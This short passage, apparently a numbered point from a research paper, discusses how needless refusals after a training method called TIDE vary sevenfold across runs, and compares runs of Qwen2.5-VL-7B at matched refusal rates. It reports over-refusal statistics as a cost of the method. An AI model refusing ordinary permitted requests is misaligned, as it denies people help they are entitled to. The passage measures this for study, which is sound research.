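7. *Several training runs.* Needless refusals after TIDE varied sevenfold between runs of one model, so a single run could make the method look almost free or very costly. Comparing runs at the same rate of needless refusals is fairer. Two runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B whose rates of unsupported answers had differed by 8.1 points then differed by at most 2.7.
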